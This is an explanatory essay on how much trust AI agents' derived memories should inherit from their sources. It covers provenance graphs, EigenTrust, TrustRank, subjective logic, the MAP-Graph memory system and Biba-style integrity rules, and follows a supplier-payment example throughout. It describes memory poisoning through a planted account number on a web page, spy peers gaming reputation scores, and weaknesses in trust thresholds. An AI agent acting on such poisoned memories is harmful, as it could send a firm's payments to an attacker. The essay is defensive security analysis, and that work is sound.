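# Trust propagation among users, documents and data sources, and whether derived memories should inherit trust

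## Users, sources, documents and derived memories as a graph

Trust propagation means judging how far to rely on something by how much one trusts its sources. People do it when they believe a stranger because a friend recommended him. Software has done it since the 1990s, in online market ratings and in webs of trust, where users of an encryption program vouched for one another's keys. Those systems nearly always assessed people or accounts.

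AI agents add a different case because they themselves write much of what they store. An agent is a program that uses a large language model to plan steps, call tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and keep notes for later tasks. It may write a note by condensing a conversation, pulling one fact out of a long page, or merging two old notes. A stored item that the agent writes from other items or sources is a derived memory item. How much trust should such an item inherit from the material it was derived from?

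Suppose an agent handles payments for a small firm. It reads a web page that gives a supplier's account number and stores the number as a memory item, M1. Ana, who runs the firm, tells the agent to pay this supplier monthly. From M1 and Ana's instruction, the agent writes a second item, M2: "pay the supplier monthly to this account". A company register also lists suppliers' account numbers, but the agent has not opened it.

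### Nodes and links

A graph can represent users, sources, documents and derived memories as nodes, and the relations between them as arrows. The common reference is *PROV-DM* (2013), a model from the web standards consortium W3C for recording provenance, meaning where an item came from and what happened to it. The model has entities (things, such as a file or an idea), activities (what happens to things over a period of time) and agents (people or programs that bear some responsibility for the result).

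*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a shared memory for teams of AI agents, uses a more specific list of eight node types: users, agents, tools, resources (such as documents), messages, memories, claims and actions. Ana is a user, the web page and the register are resources, M1 and M2 are memories, and the monthly payment is an action. M1 and M2 both contain the claim "This is the supplier's account number". The system also has ten types of link. The table lists the five that matter most here, and its last row adds one from reputation systems.

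| Link | What it records | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| wrote | who or what produced the item | the agent wrote M1 and M2 |
| derived from | the content came from another item or source | M1 from the web page; M2 from M1 and Ana's instruction |
| summarised from | the item condenses others | none yet; a digest of the week's notes would have such links |
| verified by | a trusted source or a check confirmed the item | none, since the agent has not opened the register |
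| used for | the item supported an action | M2, once the agent pays |
| vouches for | one party recommends another | Ana, if she tells the agent to rely on the register |

The derivation graph keeps only the second and third rows, and each arrow runs from an item to one of its inputs. M2 has arrows to Ana's instruction and to M1, and M1 has an arrow to the web page. The register has no arrows.

A derivation link may not show that a source shaped the result. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Making the picture involved the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. The standard does not specify how to tell use from derivation. This is difficult with a language model, because it has a lot of text in its context when it writes. A log can show that a web page was in that text, but not that the page shaped what the model wrote.

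An item can also be derived from a source that does not support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, defines nine relations and separates "derive" from "support" because a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The survey also distinguishes links by how they came to exist. The surrounding software logs some as they happen, a model or a person infers others afterwards, and the agent declares the rest itself, as when it adds a citation. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest because a citation may not support the sentence it follows.

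Entities in the W3C model have fixed aspects, so an edited note is best treated as a new entity. If the agent instead overwrites M1 with a number from elsewhere, M2's arrow will point to text that M2 was not derived from. If every version gets its own node, the arrows point only backwards in time and the graph has no loops, which makes calculations along the links much simpler.

### Four things called trust

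The word "trust" covers at least four different things in this literature, and the supplier case pulls them apart.

One is identity, meaning that the page really belongs to the supplier or the message really comes from Ana. Passwords, signatures and web certificates can more or less confirm this, but nothing else. For example, a page on the supplier's site can still show last year's account number.

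Another is reliability, or how often a source is right, which depends on the subject. Ana is the best source on what she wants done, but quite possibly a poor one on a long number she recites from memory.

Referral trust is trust in someone's judgement of others, rather than in what they do or say themselves. An honest and accurate bookkeeper may be bad at telling a supplier's real site from a copy. The agent also needs some referral trust, because it judged the page worth believing and wrote M1.

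The last is authority, meaning what an item may justify, such as an answer, a payment or a deletion. Authority and reliability can each exist without the other. The account number in the register is probably correct, but the register cannot order a payment. Ana can order one even if she has the number wrong. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) bases its defence on authority alone, with six ordered levels that run from unknown and external sources, through trusted tools and the user's history, to what the user has confirmed and what the system itself supplies. Wang and colleagues instead tie authority to the action. In MAP-Graph, a memory needs a score of 0.30 to support an answer, 0.60 for a low- or medium-risk action, and 0.85 for a high-risk one.

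Trust is commonly recorded either as a score from 0 to 1 or as a label from a few ordered levels, such as untrusted, agent-written and trusted. Suppose the firm scores the web page at 0.3, the register at 0.9 and Ana at 1.0. The first two scores express reliability. Ana's score means that the instruction is really hers and that she is entitled to give it. This is not quite reliability, because an instruction cannot be true or false. Any formula that combines 0.3 with 1.0 therefore mixes two senses of trust, which is easy to miss when both are written as decimals.

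### How an agent comes to hold derived items

Agents constantly write derived items, mostly because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and works less well as the text grows. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a developer guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes how tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages all accumulate in the model's context. This text has to be shortened, usually by another call to a language model.

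Extraction is the most familiar way to derive memories. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model receives the latest pair of messages (typically one from the user and one from the assistant), the ten messages before them, and a running summary of the whole conversation. The model then picks out facts worth keeping. Because the summary is itself derived, even a newly extracted fact can have a derived ancestor. The assistant's replies are also inputs, so a number that the agent read on a web page and repeated to Ana can enter memory as something that came up in conversation with Ana.

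Next, to merge each new fact into the store, Chhikara and colleagues' system fetches the ten most similar stored memories. The language model then adds the fact, updates an existing memory with it, deletes a memory that it contradicts, or does nothing. An update could produce M2 without anyone intending it. If the store already holds the account number and Ana's instruction arrives as complementary information about the same supplier, the model could combine the two. *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for training such memories, keeps the same four options.

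Products differ in whether a merged item keeps links to its sources. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares ten rival systems and lists three (Mem0, Memobase and Mastra) as losing or deleting sources when they update or condense memories. The comparison comes from a competitor and warrants some caution, but anyone can look up how these systems are designed to handle sources.

Some systems write new memories from existing memories alone. The benchmark *DyadMem* (2026) includes a prompt for consolidating an agent's notes that gives the model the current session's notes and the existing store, but none of the dialogue behind them. The model may also delete an old note once a new one includes its content. After a few rounds, a memory may be several steps in the graph from anything a person said or a document contained, with some of the nodes in between deleted.

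Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a feature that replaces the older turns of a long conversation with a summary that the model writes. Everything in those turns is a parent of the summary, from Ana's instructions to the results that tools returned. An attacker who wants the firm's money only has to get a false account number onto a page that the agent will read, which is a simple form of memory poisoning.

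Even without an attacker, a memory often departs from its sources. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, audited 400 memories that two existing systems had written from two collections of long conversations. The citations attached to a memory failed to support it 42.5% of the time in one collection and 51.0% in the other. A wider search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of those failures, which suggests that the recorded arrows are often incomplete rather than wrong. But 17 to 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. Language models did most of the labelling, and a human check of a sample agreed with them 96% of the time.

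In one of the unsupported cases, a woman in the conversation hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The derived memory described her as actively building the academy, with her friends supporting that effort. The academy and the supportive friends both come from the conversation, but it doesn't support the combined claim. Repeated rewriting seems to make such errors worse. For one of the models Liu and Zhao tested, the share of memories with an altered time rose from 8.4% at extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round, and the share whose status had changed between planned, uncertain and actual rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. They call these trends descriptive because other conditions also varied between rounds.

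### One memory, four results

M1 has a single parent, the web page, so if the agent copied the number correctly, M1 gets 0.3. M2 has two parents, M1 at 0.3 and Ana's instruction at 1.0, so its score depends on the rule that combines them. The last column shows what each rule would give M2 if the agent also found the same number in the register and added the register as a third parent at 0.9.

| Rule | Calculation for M2 | Result | With the register added |
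|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the smaller of 0.3 and 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Average | (0.3 + 1.0) / 2 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Maximum | the larger of 0.3 and 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These differences would decide whether the money moves. Set against MAP-Graph's thresholds, 0.3 is just enough for an answer, 0.65 would allow an action of ordinary risk, and only 1.0 would clear the bar for a high-risk one, which a payment to a new account presumably is. (MAP-Graph itself would not leave this to the score. It blocks a high-risk action outright if the system has marked any ancestor of a supporting memory as untrusted.)

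There is a case for giving M2 a score of 0.3. If the scores are probabilities, and M2 is sound only when both of its parents are, then the probability that both are sound is at most the smaller score and at least the sum of the scores minus one. With scores of 0.3 and 1.0, both limits are 0.3. The minimum and the product are equal here only because Ana's score is exactly 1.0; for ten independent sources at 0.9, the minimum is still 0.9 but the product is about 0.35. An average makes sense when several sources give an opinion on the same point, which Ana and the web page do not. The maximum would be right if Ana had vouched for all of M2, but she has never seen the account number.

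All four rules have trouble with the register column. Finding the number in a good register should make the agent more confident in it, but the minimum stays the same and the product falls. The average rises, but it would also have risen if Ana had added a second instruction about something else.

Part of the trouble is that M2 combines two claims. "Pay the supplier monthly" deserves Ana's 1.0, and "this is the supplier's account" deserves the page's 0.3. Any single score is wrong for at least one of them, which is a reason to consider splitting items into claims. M2 also connects the two claims in a way that neither source did. Ana asked for monthly payments and the page gave an account number, but nobody told the agent to send the payments to that account. The agent made that connection itself, much as the memory of the sports academy added the friends' support for it.

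There are four competing views on how to set trust for an item like M2. The first is that the system should calculate it from the scores along the links beneath M2, using a better formula than these simple ones if necessary. The second is that M2 can never have more trust than its least trusted source, so it stays at 0.3. The third is that trust in each claim in M2 should depend on checking it, so trust in the account number would depend on how it compares with the register when the agent checks. The fourth is that M2 should keep its low trust until someone entitled to raise it, such as Ana, gives recorded approval.

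## First view: trust can be calculated along the links

Ana can judge a few sources herself, such as her bookkeeper and the official company register. But her agent may read hundreds of web pages in a month and write notes from many of them, and nobody will score all of those by hand. The case for calculation is that people can supply the few judgements they are confident in, and a formula can extend them along the links to everything else. When a judgement changes, the system can run the formula again.

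Any such formula involves two choices. The first is how to combine trust along a single path. If Ana trusts the bookkeeper's judgement at 0.8 and the bookkeeper trusts a website at 0.7, Ana's trust in the site might be the product, 0.56, or the smaller number, 0.7. The second is how to combine several paths that end at the same place, for instance when an accountant also recommends the site. The formula could take the highest value, average the values, or add them up.

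The right choice depends on what the links mean. Two people who recommend the same site each offer some support for it, so a second path should raise trust in the site, or at least not lower it. But a derived memory is often sound only if all its parents are. M2 depends on both the web page and Ana's instruction, so its second parent is one more thing that can be wrong. Most of the mathematics comes from networks of recommendations, and it does not always suit derived memories.

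### EigenTrust

The best-known method comes from file sharing. In the early 2000s, people on networks such as Gnutella downloaded files directly from strangers' computers (peers), and many of the files were decoys or did not work. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed scoring the peers instead of the files, because a malicious peer can produce an almost unlimited number of fake files.

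The calculation starts from local ratings. After each download, peer i rates peer j +1 if the file was good and −1 if it was not. The sum of these ratings is s_ij. The next step, normalisation, turns each peer's sums into shares:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σₖ max(s_ik, 0)

Negative sums count as zero, and the shares each peer gives out add up to 1. Without this limit, a malicious peer could give its friends a rating of a million.

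Peer i can now form a view of a stranger, k, by collecting the opinions of the peers it has dealt with and weighting each opinion by its trust in that peer: t_ik = Σⱼ c_ij c_jk. This multiplies trust along each path and adds up the paths. One round covers friends of friends, and further rounds cover longer paths. With C as the table of shares and t as the list of trust scores, the update for the whole network is

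t(k+1) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(k) + a p

where k now counts the rounds. The raised T swaps the table's rows and columns, so that each peer collects what the others give it. The list p spreads a total of 1 over a few peers that the operators trust from the start, such as the network's designers. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that goes back to those starting peers in every round.

Take three peers, X, Y and Z, with X as the only starting peer and a = 0.2. X's balance of good downloads minus bad ones is eight with Y and two with Z, so X gives Y a share of 0.8 and Z a share of 0.2. Y's balance is five with each of the others, so Y gives them 0.5 each. Z's balance is four with Y and minus three with X, so Z gives Y the whole share of 1 and X nothing.

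| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0.200 | 0.640 | 0.160 |
| After round 2 | 0.456 | 0.256 | 0.288 |
| After many rounds | 0.365 | 0.412 | 0.223 |

In the first round, only X has trust to pass on. Y receives 0.8 of it, which the factor (1 − a) reduces to 0.64, and X gets 0.2 back because it is the starting peer. In the second round, Z receives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 from X and 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32 from Y. The total is 0.36, which (1 − a) reduces to 0.288. The scores fluctuate at first and then settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers.

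The final scores also describe a random walk. A walker moves from peer to peer, usually choosing the next one according to the shares, but jumping back to a starting peer 20% of the time. In the long run, the walker spends 41.2% of the steps at Y. A few malicious peers may rate only one another. Without the jumps, a walker who reached them would never leave, and they would accumulate the network's trust.

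Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network of 60 ordinary honest peers, three starting peers and a varying number of malicious ones. Honest peers passed on a bad file by mistake 5% of the time. When 40% of the peers were malicious and rated one another highly, about 87% of downloads were fake if users chose among the available sources at random, and about 10% if they chose in proportion to EigenTrust scores. The method still worked well when 70% of the peers were malicious, although this assumes the scores are calculated honestly. In the distributed version, other peers calculate each peer's score and settle conflicts by majority vote, and a group making up more than 40% of the network could distort the result.

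Attackers did more damage when they also sent some good files. With 20 malicious peers and 53 honest ones, they did the most damage by sending good files half of the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. They were more efficient when some malicious peers acted as spies, who sent only good files and then gave all their trust to partners who sent only fake ones. By supplying about 500 good files, attackers using spies got around 5,000 fake files downloaded, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker supplied the same number of good files but mixed them with fake ones.

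EigenTrust uses a peer's reliability as a stand-in for referral trust, assuming that peers who provide good files will also rate others honestly. The spies exploit this assumption by providing good files while rating others dishonestly.

Kamvar and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not address a peer that sends one virus in every hundred uploads. The scores reduce the average rate of bad files. That is useful when a bad file wastes a few minutes, but much less useful when a single bad item does serious harm, as a payment to the wrong account would.

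Normalisation also makes it hard to set a threshold, because someone with almost no positive ratings can get the same score as someone with mostly positive ones. *Flow-based reputation* (Simone, Škorić and Zannone, 2012) gives an example in which Alice has rated Bob, Charlie and David 1,000 times each. In one scenario, Bob has one positive rating and Charlie nine, all their other ratings are neutral, and David has 900 negative ratings. In the other, Bob has 100 positive ratings and Charlie 900, while David has 200 positive and 200 negative ones. In both scenarios, the normalised scores are 0.1 for Bob, 0.9 for Charlie and 0 for David.

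An EigenTrust score therefore has meaning only relative to other peers' scores. The scores also add up to 1 across the network, so a typical score shrinks as peers join, and a fixed threshold, such as requiring 0.60 before an agent acts, would make no sense. Simone and colleagues propose a calculation that does not discard negative ratings and keeps all ratings on a fixed scale from 0 (very bad) through 0.5 (neutral) to 1 (very good).

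### TrustRank

*Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) applied much the same mathematics to web pages a year after EigenTrust. Spammers were building pages solely to mislead search engines. Experts could recognise most of these pages but could not check the whole web. TrustRank starts with a small set of seed pages that a person has checked, then passes trust from each page to the pages it links to.

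Calculating trust along links relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The reverse does not hold, since spam pages often link to good ones. Good pages do sometimes link to spam, as when a spammer posts a link on a respectable message board or puts up a useful page with hidden links to spam. Trust should therefore weaken with distance from the seeds. Dampening multiplies trust by a factor β below 1 at each link, so a page two links away gets β². Splitting divides a page's trust equally among the pages it links to, on the theory that people choose links less carefully when they add hundreds of them. TrustRank does both, with β set to 0.85.

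The researchers tested it on everything the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003, grouped into about 31 million sites. They ranked the sites by how much of the web could be reached from them, removed those that no major web directory listed, and examined the top 1,250 by hand. Only 178 became seeds, because each seed also had to be controlled by an identifiable institution or company. One of the three researchers, who had watched professional spam hunters at work, made these judgements and also judged a separate test sample of 1,000 sites. Of the 748 usable sites in that sample, 613 were good and 135 were spam.

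The researchers divided the sites into 20 groups by score, and the top five contained almost no spam. When they ranked the same sites by PageRank, which measures a page's importance from its links without hand-checked seeds, nearly 20% of the second-highest group was spam.

Lower scores were much less informative. In the top ten groups together, 86% of the sample sites were good, not much better than the 82% in the whole sample. These groups contained only 55% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no incoming links, so their scores could not be calculated from links. A small supplier's website could easily be one of these.

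EigenTrust and TrustRank give everyone the same list of scores. Stannat and Pouwelse (2019), in *A Random Walk based Trust Ranking in Distributed Systems*, argue that trust should depend on who is asking. They propose a random walk for the file-sharing network Tribler that starts from the peer requesting the ranking and keeps returning to it. The links reflect the net amount of data one peer has supplied to another. The method simulates many short walks and estimates the scores from how often they visit each peer, which also makes the scores easier to update as new transactions arrive.

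The choice of starting point can change the ranking. If Y replaces X as the starting peer in the earlier example, X's score drops from 0.365 to 0.215, which puts it below Z at 0.249. For an agent's memory, the natural starting point would be the people and sources that its user trusts. Two firms running identical software could then both be right to score the same web page differently.

### Telling the unknown from the distrusted

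EigenTrust gives a share of zero both to a peer that has sent only fakes and to one that nobody has met. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic to distinguish such cases. It replaces the single score with an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A complete stranger gets (0, 0, 1), and a source with a long record of being wrong gets roughly (0, 1, 0). When a single probability is needed, the system multiplies the uncertainty by the fraction of such sources that are good in general and adds the result to the belief.

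An operation called discounting handles a single path. Suppose Ana's opinion of the bookkeeper's judgement is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and the bookkeeper's opinion of a website is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). Ana's opinion of the site is then:

- belief: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- uncertainty: 1 − 0.56 − 0.08 = 0.36

Ordinary multiplication would also give 0.56, but it would not show whether the other 0.44 was evidence against the site or a lack of evidence. Here most of it is a lack of evidence. If Ana had no faith in the bookkeeper's judgement, the result would be (0, 0, 1), because praise from a bad judge is not evidence for or against the site.

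Fusion combines several paths. For two opinions with beliefs b₁ and b₂ and uncertainties u₁ and u₂, the usual version is

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

and disbelief follows the same formula as belief. Each belief is multiplied by the other opinion's uncertainty, so a vague opinion barely changes a firm one. If the accountant's recommendation also leaves Ana with (0.56, 0.08, 0.36), fusing the two gives about (0.68, 0.10, 0.22). Her belief has risen and her uncertainty has fallen, as they should when two people have looked at the site separately.

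But perhaps the accountant never looked at the site and is repeating what the bookkeeper said. Both paths then include the same link, from the bookkeeper to the site. Fusion counts that one judgement twice, which makes Ana more certain without any new evidence.

Double counting is a particular danger with derived memories because agents often rewrite the same material. Suppose the web page has a 0.3 chance of giving the right account number, and the agent writes two notes from it. A formula that treats the notes as independent will put the chance that at least one is right at 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. A third note from the same doubtful page adds no evidence, but it raises the result to about 0.66, which is above the 0.60 that MAP-Graph requires for an action of ordinary risk.

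If the graph records the shared link, the system can drop one of the paths or divide the evidence between them. It cannot do this when the copying happened outside the graph, or when one party secretly runs several of the sources. EigenTrust and TrustRank avoid counting trust from a shared link twice because they divide trust wherever paths branch, so the paths together can never deliver more trust than passed through that link. However, their scores only show how sources rank against each other.

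### MAP-Graph

In MAP-Graph, Wang and colleagues applied these ideas to the shared memory of AI agents. Each memory gets a path trust, which is the product of six factors, capped at 1.

| Factor | How the system sets it |
|---|---|
| Source trust | the lowest trust of any original source; 0.80 if there is no record of one |
| Integrity | 1, multiplied by 0.25 if any ancestor is untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 if any is private, and by 0.15 if someone has withdrawn access to any |
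| Transformation | 1 minus 0.10 for a summary, 0.08 for an agent's message and 0.03 for each later rewriting; never below 0.35 |
| Permission | 1 if the agent may read the memory, 0 if not |
| Verification | 1 plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| Writer | the reliability of the agent that wrote the memory, normally 0.95 |

MAP-Graph multiplies trust along a path, as EigenTrust does, but when a memory has several original sources, it uses the trust of the least trusted one, which is the main idea of the second view. When an agent searches the memory, the system multiplies each memory's path trust by how closely that memory matches the query and returns the five with the highest scores.

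The system filters memories by permission before this ranking. An agent can read a derived memory only if it may read all of the memory's recorded inputs. If no other agent may read them all, only the agent that wrote the memory can read it. Wang and colleagues keep permission out of the graded score because a private memory that matched the query very well could overcome a low permission score. A memory of doubtful reliability can still be useful, so the system ranks it lower but keeps it available.

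The system runs a second check when the agent proposes an action. It blocks high-risk actions with tainted ancestors and compares trust with the threshold for the action's risk. If trust is too low, the system withholds material, calls for verification or asks the user. The comparison uses the highest trust among the supporting memories, which could be a weakness. Suppose Ana's instruction is stored as a separate memory with a trust of 0.95, and the payment relies on that memory and on M1. The instruction alone would clear the 0.85 threshold for a high-risk action. Only an explicit mark against the web page would then stop the payment, however low the page's score.

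The team tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks in corporate work, software engineering and research assistance. In each task, four agents with different roles took turns and then proposed a simulated action. The system had to allow the action, block it, call for verification or withhold material. A third of the tasks were clean. The others involved poisoned memories, private material, withdrawn permissions, or actions too risky to take on the available evidence.

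MAP-Graph succeeded on 94.96% of the tasks, but this measure counts any safe intervention as a success when the action should not go ahead. It chose exactly the right response in 72.70% of them. It allowed 90.22% of the clean tasks, slightly more than any of the seven comparison systems, so it did not achieve its safety by refusing everything.

The most revealing comparison system, flat provenance, had the same kinds of information about each memory as MAP-Graph but did not trace ancestors through the graph. The other rows in the table are versions of MAP-Graph with one part removed. An unsafe action is one the system should not have allowed, and attack success is measured only on the 450 tasks with poisoned memories.

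| Version | Task success | Unsafe actions | Attack success | Unauthorised reads let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MAP-Graph | 94.96% | 1.52% | 0% | 0% |
| No path trust | 87.37% | 8.56% | 0% | 0% |
| No permission filter | 96.00% | 0.04% | 0.22% | 100% |
| No rules about tainted ancestors | 70.67% | 25.41% | 32.89% | 0% |
| No check before actions | 69.44% | 27.00% | 34.89% | 0% |
| Flat provenance | 74.67% | 20.81% | 36.44% | 43.08% |

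These results support recording ancestry more strongly than calculating a score from it. Even with path trust switched off, the rules about tainted ancestors and the check before actions were enough to stop every poisoned-memory attack and to keep withdrawn or private material from leading to a forbidden action. The score substantially reduced unsafe actions in the tasks where the evidence was too weak for the risk. The reported rates imply that these 450 tasks produced 41 unsafe actions with the score and about 231 without it.

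The permission filter shows why overall success can be a misleading measure. Removing the filter improved the results because the agents had more material to work with and the later check still stopped nearly all forbidden actions. But it also let agents read material they weren't permitted to see, which no later check can undo.

Much of MAP-Graph's advantage over flat provenance also seems to depend on the language model. The main test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that approved many bad actions by itself. Wang and colleagues repeated 540 of the tasks with two other small models. With Qwen, flat provenance allowed about 122 unsafe actions and MAP-Graph allowed 11. The counts were 14 and 7 with Llama-3.1-8B, and 7 and 1 with GLM-4-9B. Flat provenance had the higher success rate on GLM, 88.89% against 86.30%. MAP-Graph was safer with all three models, but there were far fewer unsafe actions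 for it to prevent when the model was more cautious.

The tests have other limits. Each system ran only once, on tasks built from templates, and the researchers adapted three of the rival systems themselves. The software emptied the memory after every task, so the tests don't show how the scores change when an agent rewrites its notes for months. The benchmark also supplied the trust values and the labels for private or poisoned material. The experiment shows how well the system uses correct values and labels, which a real firm would first have to get.

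### The supplier's account number

Suppose Ana's firm adopts a simple version of this view, multiplying trust along the links and applying a factor of 0.9 for each derivation step because each rewriting may introduce an error. M1 gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. M2 gets 0.27 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.243, where 1.0 is Ana's trust. Both are below the 0.30 that MAP-Graph requires even for an answer, so the agent could not use the number without a further check.

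That outcome is sensible, but the meaning of 0.243 is unclear. Gyöngyi and colleagues give the clearest standard. Ideally, a page's trust score is the probability that the page is good, so about 70 of every 100 pages scoring 0.7 would be good. They consider this very hard to achieve and settle for scores that put pages in the right order. By the ideal standard, about 243 of every 1,000 memories like M2 should be sound. Nobody has checked whether they are, and the web page's score of 0.3 was itself someone's estimate.

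The factor of 0.9 has no better basis. Liu and Zhao's audit found no support for about a fifth of memories, which suggests a factor nearer 0.8 for writing a memory. Their figures for repeated rewriting also cast doubt on using any constant factor. If each round had done as much damage as extraction did, roughly a third of memories would have had altered times by the fourth round. The actual share was about twice that, although other conditions varied too.

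Small changes to the factor have large effects over several steps. If a correct account number in the register has a trust of 0.9, a note of it stays above the 0.60 threshold for one step with a factor of 0.8, three steps with 0.9, and seven with 0.95. The number of steps also depends partly on the system's design. One memory system may extract a fact and merge it into the store with a single call to a language model, while another uses two calls and applies the factor twice. And an agent can make any number of exact copies of an account number without losing anything, but one careless summary of a negotiation may lose the main point.

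MAP-Graph's more detailed constants do not remove the difficulty, because the formula gives the same bonus for an irrelevant instruction as for independent confirmation. Suppose that the web page has a score of 0.3 but is not marked as untrusted, and that M2 counts as one rewriting. M1 then gets 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. M2 loses 3% for the rewriting but gains 5% because Ana is a highly trusted ancestor, even though she has never seen the account number. It ends up at 0.290, slightly above M1. If the agent also found the number in the register and recorded the register as an ancestor, M2 would rise only to 0.304.

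People have to choose these constants, and the choice is as much about policy as it is technical. In EigenTrust, the operators pick the starting peers, and the method protects against malicious groups only if none of those peers belongs to one. In TrustRank, a single researcher approved the seeds. Wang and colleagues describe their scoring as a fixed rule, not a learned estimate of factual correctness. Their experiments switched off whole components but didn't try other values for the constants.

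A firm could test its own constants by checking a few hundred stored memories against their sources and the outside world, then comparing the share that were right in each band of scores with the scores in that band. File-sharing networks got this feedback constantly, because users soon found out whether a download worked. Agents get much less feedback on their memories. A wrong account number, for example, may not be noticed until the supplier complains that nobody has paid.

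## Second view: a derived item is trusted no more than its least trusted source

The minimum rule needs no constants, unlike a calculated score. If an agent writes a note from a trusted instruction and an untrusted web page, the note is untrusted, no matter how many trusted sources went into it or how often the agent rewrites it. The rule comes from computer security, where researchers in the 1970s worked out how to stop secrets from leaking, then reversed the same mathematics to stop bad data from spreading.

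### From secrecy to trust

Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) deals with secrets. A program could read a secret file and copy its contents into an unclassified one, so preventing people with a low clearance from opening the secret file isn't enough. Denning therefore gave every piece of data a security class. When a program computes a result from several inputs, the result gets the lowest class that is at least as high as every input's class. If the classes form a single line from unclassified to top secret, this is the highest class among the inputs, so a summary of a public memo and a secret report is secret.

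A system can have classes that are not ranked against each other. In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. A document that draws on medical and financial records belongs to the class "medical and financial", which is above both "medical" and "financial" but neither above nor below "criminal". Such an ordering is a lattice if every pair of classes has a nearest class above both and a nearest class below both.

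Denning also required that if a program may copy a to b and b to c, it may also copy a to c, since it could do so in two steps anyway. Checking each step is therefore enough to check any sequence of steps.

A year later, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) applied similar ideas to integrity, meaning protection from improper changes. Kenneth Biba wrote the report for the US Air Force, and security researchers usually call its approach the Biba model. One of its examples is a database of transport routes. Almost anyone may read it, so its secrecy level is low, but military planners depend on it in an emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to alter it. A single level cannot express both facts, so data needs a separate integrity level. When data from several sources is combined, the result takes the highest secrecy level among them but the lowest integrity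 level.

The report describes several ways to enforce this. Under the low-water mark policy, a program drops to the level of the least trusted item it has read, and from then on it can change only items at or below that level. MITRE found this awkward in practice, because a program that has read one bad file can recover only by starting again. A stricter policy forbids programs to read anything below their own level. A third policy lowers the level of the data instead of blocking the program. The report calls it ill-suited to computer systems, because careless programs would reduce everything to the lowest level, and because it reveals improper changes but doesn't prevent them.

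Recent designs for agent memory nevertheless use that rejected option. *AgentKernel* (2026), for example, labels each memory item separately, so that one bad input does not give a whole session the worst label. Otherwise, an agent could write nothing trustworthy after opening a single web page, and would be of little use. These designs also add a check before the agent acts, to prevent harm as well as reveal it.

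### The rule and its proof

Let T(x) be the trust of item x, which can be a score or a label. If the agent writes x from parents p₁ to pₙ, the rule is

T(x) ≤ min(T(p₁), …, T(pₙ))

A system normally sets T(x) equal to the minimum, but it may set it lower, for instance to allow for copying errors. When some labels can't be ranked against each other, the system instead uses the highest label that is no higher than any parent's. For example, if the firm approves one source only for payments and another only for mailings, an item written from both is approved for neither.

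Now take any chain of items x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which the agent wrote each item partly from the one before it.

1. Since xᵢ₋₁ is a parent of xᵢ, the rule gives T(xᵢ) ≤ T(xᵢ₋₁) at every step.
2. Joining the steps gives T(xₙ) ≤ T(xₙ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ T(x₀), so trust never rises along the chain.

The rule holds for every chain that ends at an item, so the item can never have more trust than any of its ancestors. Multiplying the parents' scores also obeys the rule, because the product of numbers between 0 and 1 is never more than the smallest of them. Averaging the scores or taking the maximum can break it. MAP-Graph's formula can also break it slightly, as when its bonus for a trusted ancestor lifted M2 just above M1.

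Taking the minimum also avoids two problems with calculated scores. Extra notes from the same doubtful page do not raise the result, and the result is the same whether a memory system extracts and merges a fact in one step or two.

But the minimum is only an upper limit on trust. It can be far too high as an estimate of how likely an item is to be true, because it doesn't account for mistakes the language model adds. If everything used to derive the false memory of the sports academy had come from a trusted person, the rule would have allowed full trust in that memory.

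*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for protecting agent memory that has not yet been built. It deals with this by counting the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, because hostile text can steer what the model writes. Everything the model stores then gets the lowest level, even a summary of Ana's own instructions, until its owner approves it. If the model counts as a source, the rule covers the model's own errors, but almost no derived memory can justify an action without approval.

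### An attacker chooses the weakest source

The main argument for the rule is that attackers can choose which source to alter. Suppose an agent writes a payment note from nine documents with a score of 1.0 and one web page with a score of 0.1. The average is 0.91, enough to pass MAP-Graph's threshold for high-risk actions. But an attacker will put a false account number on whichever page is easiest to alter. The other nine documents may not contain an account number at all, so their high scores are no evidence that the number is correct. Averaging might be reasonable if errors were accidental, because the web page supplies only a small part of the note and a random mistake in it would probably do little harm.

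MITRE's report is also about deliberate attacks. It compares a direct attack to an assault with a knife and an indirect one to poison in food. Searching visitors for knives will not stop someone with access to the kitchen from poisoning the food.

Labels that depend on the kind of source also prevent an attacker from earning trust through good behaviour, the way the EigenTrust spies did. If every web page is labelled "untrusted", a page keeps that label regardless of its record.

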